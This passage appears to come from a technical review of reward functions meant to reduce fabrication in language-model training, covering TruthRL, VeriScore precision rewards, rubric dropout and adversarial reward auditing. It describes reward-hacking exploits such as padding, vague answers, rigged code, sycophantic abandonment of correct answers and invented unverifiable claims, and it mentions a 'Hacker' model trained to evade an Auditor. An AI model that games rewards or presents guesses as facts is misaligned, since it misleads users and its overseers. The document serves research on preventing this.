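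The behaviour still occurs in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the same release, describes Anthropic's review of 886 sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5. The recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. The case studies don't measure how common such failures are. The cause of the fall in test scores is also unclear. Successive models differ in their size, data and training as well as their rewards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one reward fix.

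## Which reward fixes reduce fabrication, and what do they cost?

Studies that train the same starting model under several rewards make it easier to see the effect of a single reward fix. Some of these rewards compare the model's answers with facts. Others only make an existing score harder to exploit, and their effect on truthfulness is much less certain.

### Making a wrong answer worse than a refusal

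Truth is easiest to check when a question has a short, known answer. In *The Hallucination Tax*, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, and training removed most of the models' refusals. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used three levels instead:

$$r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the answer is correct},\\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains},\\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong}.\end{cases}$$

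In the earlier group of eight answers, with one right, four wrong and three refusals, the GRPO advantages of the five attempts added up to +1.13 when wrong answers and refusals both earned 0. Under the three-level reward, the right answer has an advantage of +1.98, each refusal +0.54 and each wrong answer −0.90, so the advantages of the five attempts add up to −1.62. Training then discourages the model from attempting this question. It would encourage attempts if the group had more right answers than wrong ones.

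Wei and colleagues trained two open-weight models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. They compared the three-level reward with a two-level one that gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. Each cell below gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over the four sets.

| Model and setting | Before training | Two-level reward | Three-level reward |
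|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with retrieved documents | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |

The two-level reward produced the most right answers in every row, but when the models answered from memory, they also gave more wrong answers than before training. Compared with the two-level reward, the three-level reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points and the rate of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. The loss of accuracy was proportionally largest on difficult questions. On a set that requires several steps of reasoning, Qwen's accuracy from memory fell from 7.9% before training to 3.6% with the three-level reward.

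Another experiment tested Llama with retrieved documents on CRAG and varied only the reward for abstaining. This is close to a direct test of what happens when developers discourage refusals.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |

Under the guess-or-abstain rule, a model rewarded 0.5, 0 or −0.5 for abstaining should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 75%, 50% or 25% respectively. Lowering the reward from 0.5 to 0 cut abstentions by 9.7 percentage points, adding 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 of wrong ones. About 63% of the extra answers were right, within the predicted range of 50% to 75%. Lowering the reward again to −0.5, which penalizes abstaining, added only 1.1 points of right answers and 7.5 of wrong ones. Just 13% of those extra answers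 were right, below the predicted minimum of 25%, so the model may have been overconfident on the questions it knew least about.

A model can exploit the three-level reward by abstaining from every question. This scores 0, which is higher than either untrained model's average when answering from memory. The trained models didn't go that far. On school arithmetic, which wasn't in the training, Llama abstained on only 2.7% of problems, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. A version that Wei and colleagues had trained to imitate "I don't know" on questions beyond its knowledge abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

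They also tried giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. This did slightly worse than the plain three-level reward. They suggest a list of unknown questions made before training goes out of date as the model changes.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A report or biography may contain fifty facts and has no single correct answer. FActScore (2023) has a language model split such a text into short claims that can each be true or false, then check each one against Wikipedia. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932 and spans 503 metres" becomes one claim about the date and one about the length. SAFE (2024) checks the claims with web searches instead. The score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

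Researchers designed these methods to evaluate finished models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a successor, VeriScore, as a training reward. If an answer makes $T$ checkable claims and the search results support $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu W,$$

where $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The middle term rewards detail and the last is meant to keep answers relevant. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

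Four made-up biographies show why precision needs the other terms.

| Biography | Supported claims | All claims | $F/T$ | $F/(T+1)$ | With detail term, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Five well-known facts | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Useful account with two errors | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Twenty true facts about the person's profession | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.26 |

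Precision alone gives full marks to an answer that states a single safe fact. Chen and colleagues add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also lowers the score of very short answers. The detail term also favours longer answers. Neither prevents answers that are accurate and detailed but nearly useless. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

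Without the detail and relevance terms, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds $F/(T+1)$, the answer's current score. The precision term therefore discourages guesses more strongly when the rest of the answer is more accurate.

Chen and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate its own most accurate answers, then trained it with GRPO under five versions of the reward. The table shows averages across six benchmarks. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's.

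| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
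| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Every version reduced unsupported claims both per answer and as a share of all claims. Rewards for coverage, by contrast, had tended to add false statements even when they did not make each statement less reliable. Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims here, although Chen and colleagues warn that a precision reward leads to shorter, less detailed answers. However, the answers became less relevant. GPT-4o least liked the answers from the version with the highest precision, and a closer look found general statements with little bearing on the question.

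The relevance term largely solved this, although at $\mu=0.1$ it adds only as much to the reward as ten points of precision. Giving more weight to detail brought back some of the unsupported claims. In an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more claim raises the expected reward if the model is more than 73% confident in it. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 65%.

The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check each answer, far too slow for training. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by processing claims in parallel, but the checker still used 32 high-end graphics processors, while training the model and generating its answers used 40. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids some of this work by preparing a factual checklist for each question in advance.

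No human checked the results, because checking one long answer costs an estimated $4. Like training, the final evaluation used VeriScore, but with different underlying models. This guards against a model that has learned the quirks of one checker, but not against a weakness in VeriScore's procedure, such as a tendency to accept any claim that resembles a search result.

### Giving nothing to an answer with any error

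Rewarding precision lets a model offset an invented claim with true but trivial ones. An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to an answer with no unsupported claims and 0 to any other. Wei and colleagues cite one such proposal, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which checks answers against retrieved documents.

An all-or-nothing reward, which gives credit only if every claim is supported, penalizes length heavily. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with one claim earns 0.95 on average, one with five earns 0.77, and one with ten earns 0.60. Plain precision, the share of claims that are supported, would average 0.95 for all three. Under the all-or-nothing reward, adding a claim never raises the expected score unless another part of the reward function rewards it.

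The grounding-only reward in *From Refuse to Richness* worked this way. It shortened answers and made the models worse at tasks that had little to do with grounding. Wang and colleagues tested their models on CL-bench, which grades answers against checklists, and on creative writing, where a judge compares each text with one by a fixed opponent.

| Model and reward | CL-bench score | Creative-writing wins |
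|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, before training | 0.126 | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 0.090 | 10.8% |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | 0.136 | 29.2% |
| **Llama 8B**, before training | 0.064 | 4.6% |
| Grounding only | 0.017 | 1.6% |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | 0.095 | 5.8% |

A model that has learned to write briefly and cautiously seems to do so even in a story, where nothing needs grounding. The combined reward avoided this loss on both models, but it also removed much of the gain in fully grounded answers.

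### Penalising reports that are too long or too short

A developer can also limit length in both directions. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained a model to read another model's internal activations and list the instructions that the other model had received, such as "be polite" or "don't mention the party". If the true list has $K$ instructions and the report has $n$ bullet points, the reward is

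$$r=C-0.4H-0.15\,[\,n-1.5K\,]_+-0.15\,[\,0.5K-n\,]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the share of true instructions that the report covers, and $H$ is the share of its bullet points that nothing in the prompt or response supports. The last two terms penalise reports that are too long or too short. With six true instructions, a report can have three to nine bullet points without penalty. One with eleven loses 0.30, and so does one that squeezes everything into a single bullet point.

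Each length limit blocks one exploit. Without the limits, a model could lower $H$ by padding its report with true paraphrases, which add bullet points but no false ones. It could also merge many instructions into one vague bullet point that is unlikely to count as false. The limits still allow some padding. A report with four correct bullet points and one false one can add four paraphrases without penalty, which lowers $H$ from 20% to 11%.

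The weight of 0.4 also encourages guessing. Suppose a report has correctly listed five of the six instructions and the model could guess the sixth. If the guess has probability $p$ of being right, it adds $p/6$ to coverage and $0.4(1-p)/6$ to the hallucination penalty on average, so guessing raises the expected reward whenever $p$ exceeds 29%. Gressel and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want the system to reveal hidden or malicious instructions. They argue that a missed instruction goes unnoticed, whereas a person reviewing the report can see a false one. For the support tickets, an invented explanation is the worse error, because customers notice a missing explanation but not an invented one. With a hallucination weight of 9, the same guess would raise the expected reward only if $p$ exceeded 90%.

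After the model had learned from sample lists, reinforcement learning raised its average coverage from 69.1% to 76.7% and lowered the share of unsupported bullet points from 3.7% to 2.0%. Coverage was similar across four random seeds. But the comparison covers the whole reinforcement learning stage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalties. Unsupported bullet points are also a narrow kind of fabrication.

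The length penalty can also outweigh accuracy. GPT-5.5, which saw only the other model's response, recovered 91.9% of the instructions in ordinary requests with no unsupported bullet points, yet its average reward was 0.396. The length penalty must account for the 0.52 difference. These requests usually contain a single task, and five bullet points for one instruction lower the reward by 0.525. A fixed limit like this works only if the developer knows roughly how long a good answer should be.

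### Changing the rubric at every step

An exploit pays reliably when the same criteria apply at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left the rubric as it was but ignored a random part of it each time. The reward is still the weighted share of criteria that the judge accepts, with weights $w_k$ and verdicts $g_k$ as before, but a criterion counts only if $m_k=1$ at that step:

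$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

The same selection applies to every answer to a given prompt, so GRPO can still compare the answers. The method requires no extra judge calls.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Earlier experiments had replaced this judge with a stronger verifier, which reduced grading errors. Here the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only graded answers to separate test questions every 20 training steps, because it costs about 20 times as much per token. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Undeserved credit" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and Sonnet rejected.

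| Subject and reward | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Undeserved credit, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score. It slowed the later decline, but the science model still lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who could afford the stronger judge would have done better to stop the science run without dropout at its peak score of 67.5. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower average than using all of them, perhaps because too few remained to describe a good answer.

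None of these figures measures factual accuracy directly. The closest is the stronger judge's pass rate on a group of medical criteria, which rose from 50.2% to 54.1%, but that group combines accuracy with completeness and attention to context. A higher rubric score is weak evidence of accuracy, since the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained met more criteria while making more incorrect claims per answer. The science rubrics include criteria about citations, but almost no answer met them, with or without dropout.

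There is also a mathematical reason to think dropout does little against a false answer that meets the criteria as well as a true one. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, dropout changes an answer's expected advantage only by a constant factor, though it also adds noise. Suppose one answer beats its group on a single criterion of weight 5 and another beats it on five criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both have an expected lead of 2.5, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first and about 1.1 for the second. The noise slows training toward exploits that depend on one criterion. An invented but detailed medical answer may satisfy many criteria at once, in which case its lead is steadier and dropout slows it less.

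Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes it only 12.5% of the time. When Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, the stronger judge's scores rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and subject.

### Training a second model to find the exploits

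Developers can also search for exploits before training the model they intend to use. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal activations to learn to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Hacker also earns reward for avoiding detection, so both improve together.

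The Auditor then stays fixed while the researchers train the final model. If the reward model gives an answer the score $R$ and the Auditor gives it a probability $A$ of being genuine, the new reward is

$$R_{\text{new}}=R\,A^{\gamma}.$$

In a test on answers with similarly high rewards, the Auditor's average score was 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma=2$, answers with those scores would keep about 79% and 4% of their reward, respectively. The formula works only for positive rewards, because shrinking a negative reward would raise it.

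The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Abandoned answers" measures how often the model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

| Training | Abandoned answers | Summary length, tokens | Summary ROUGE-L | Rigged code solutions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 22.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 341 | 24.1 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
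| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 23.8 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 25.0 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The figures for abandoned answers come closest to measuring truth, because a model that abandons a correct answer to please the user ends up agreeing with something false. The Auditor nearly eliminated the increase in abandoned answers that the ordinary reward caused. But nobody checked whether the claims in the summaries were true, and ROUGE-L can't show whether the shorter summaries contained fewer fabrications.

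Beigi and colleagues explain the gap between the last two rows by saying that a policy can eventually find a way around a retrained reward model, while the Auditor acts continuously. But the Auditor, like the retrained reward model, is fixed during this stage, so it may just be the better detector.

Some evidence suggests that the Auditor also detects exploits it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained only on flattery cut average response length from 347 tokens to 178, although it reduced rigged code much less, from 61.3% to 48.2%. The difficulty with fabrication is finding reliable examples of good answers to train the Auditor on. Beigi and colleagues started with answers that people had preferred and confirmed them with a separate measure for each task. To do the same for explanations of billing errors, someone would have to check them against the billing records. Otherwise, the Auditor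 would learn to treat convincing inventions as genuine when people had preferred them. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss failures that come from the preference data.

### Facts that nobody can look up

Every check on truth needs something to compare the answer with. The three-level reward requires questions with known answers. A claim checker requires a page that mentions the fact, and there may be no such page for an obscure person.

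Suppose a search finds support for 95% of true claims about famous people but only 40% of true claims about obscure people, and wrongly accepts 5% of false claims about either group. A claim about an obscure person that is 90% likely to be true then has a 36.5% chance of earning credit, while a claim about a famous person that is only 50% likely to be true has a 50% chance. Training on this reward would teach the model to leave out facts about obscure people that it probably knows.

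The developer could instead ignore claims for which the search finds no evidence either way. The reward would then penalize neither obscure true facts nor invented ones. If it also favored detail or coverage, the safest way for a model to earn more reward could be to invent claims that nobody can look up. Fabrication would then increase, but a measure of precision that ignored the same claims would not detect the increase.

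None of these studies measures how often a checker fails for this reason. Their biography results show only that such questions remain hard. After Chen and colleagues' training with precision and relevance, only 47.1% of the claims in biographies had support, up from 25.9%. In *From Refuse to Richness*, almost no biography written from memory was fully grounded under any of the rewards. Wang and colleagues attribute this to limits in the models' knowledge, not to missing evidence, and suggest giving the model access to documents.

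The ticket company is in a better position because the billing record exists and is private rather than obscure. A program with access to the record could check an explanation of the second March charge, which a public web search could not do.

### How the fixes compare

The measured effects below come from different models and tasks, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Fix | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked | Measured effect on truth | Cost |
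|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level reward (Wei and colleagues) | Short answers against a known answer | Questions without one; claims in long texts | Wrong answers 54% → 19% (Llama, with documents) | 6–10 points of accuracy compared with the two-level reward |
| Precision and relevance (Chen and colleagues) | Each claim against web searches | Importance of each fact; facts missing from the web | Unsupported claims per answer 22.1 → 10.8; no human check | 32 processors to run the checker |
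| All-or-nothing grounding (Wang and colleagues) | Whether any sentence lacks support | What the answer omits | Fully grounded answers 21% → 41% (Qwen) | Coverage 0.46 → 0.33; weaker creative writing |
| Two-sided penalty (Gressel and colleagues) | Coverage, unsupported items and length | Padding within the length limits | Unsupported items 3.7% → 2.0% | Needs a true list for each training example |
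| Rubric dropout (Yang and colleagues) | The same criteria, a random part at a time | Any falsehood that the judge accepts | Not measured separately | No extra judge calls; harmful at 60% |
| Adversarial auditing (Beigi and colleagues) | Signs of known exploits in the reward model's activations | Inventions that resemble preferred answers | Abandoned correct answers 68% → 36%; claims not checked | A second model, a classifier and access to the reward model's activations |
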